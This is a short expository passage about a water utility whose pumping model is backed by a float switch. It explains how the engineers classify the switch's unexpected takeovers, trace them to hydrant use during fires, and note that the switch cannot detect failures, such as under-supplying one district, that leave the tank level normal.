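The engineers expect the switch to take over once every 1,000 hours, but in 5,000 hours it does so 20 times instead of five. Four events are under-predictions on hot days, three are late commands and 13 are unclassified. The engineers compare the 13 with other records and find that firefighters were drawing water from nearby hydrants each time. They add "sudden demand from hydrants" to the triggering conditions and arrange for the fire service's control room to alert the pump controller. If the next 5,000 hours include a similar number of fires but only two such takeovers, the alert has probably helped.

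The company learned this without letting the tank run dry, because the float switch turned each failure into a near miss with a complete record. But the switch reacts only to the water level. If the model kept the tank at the right level by sending too little water to one district, the switch would never take over. The engineers would need pressure readings or complaints from that district to discover that their list was missing a class of failure.
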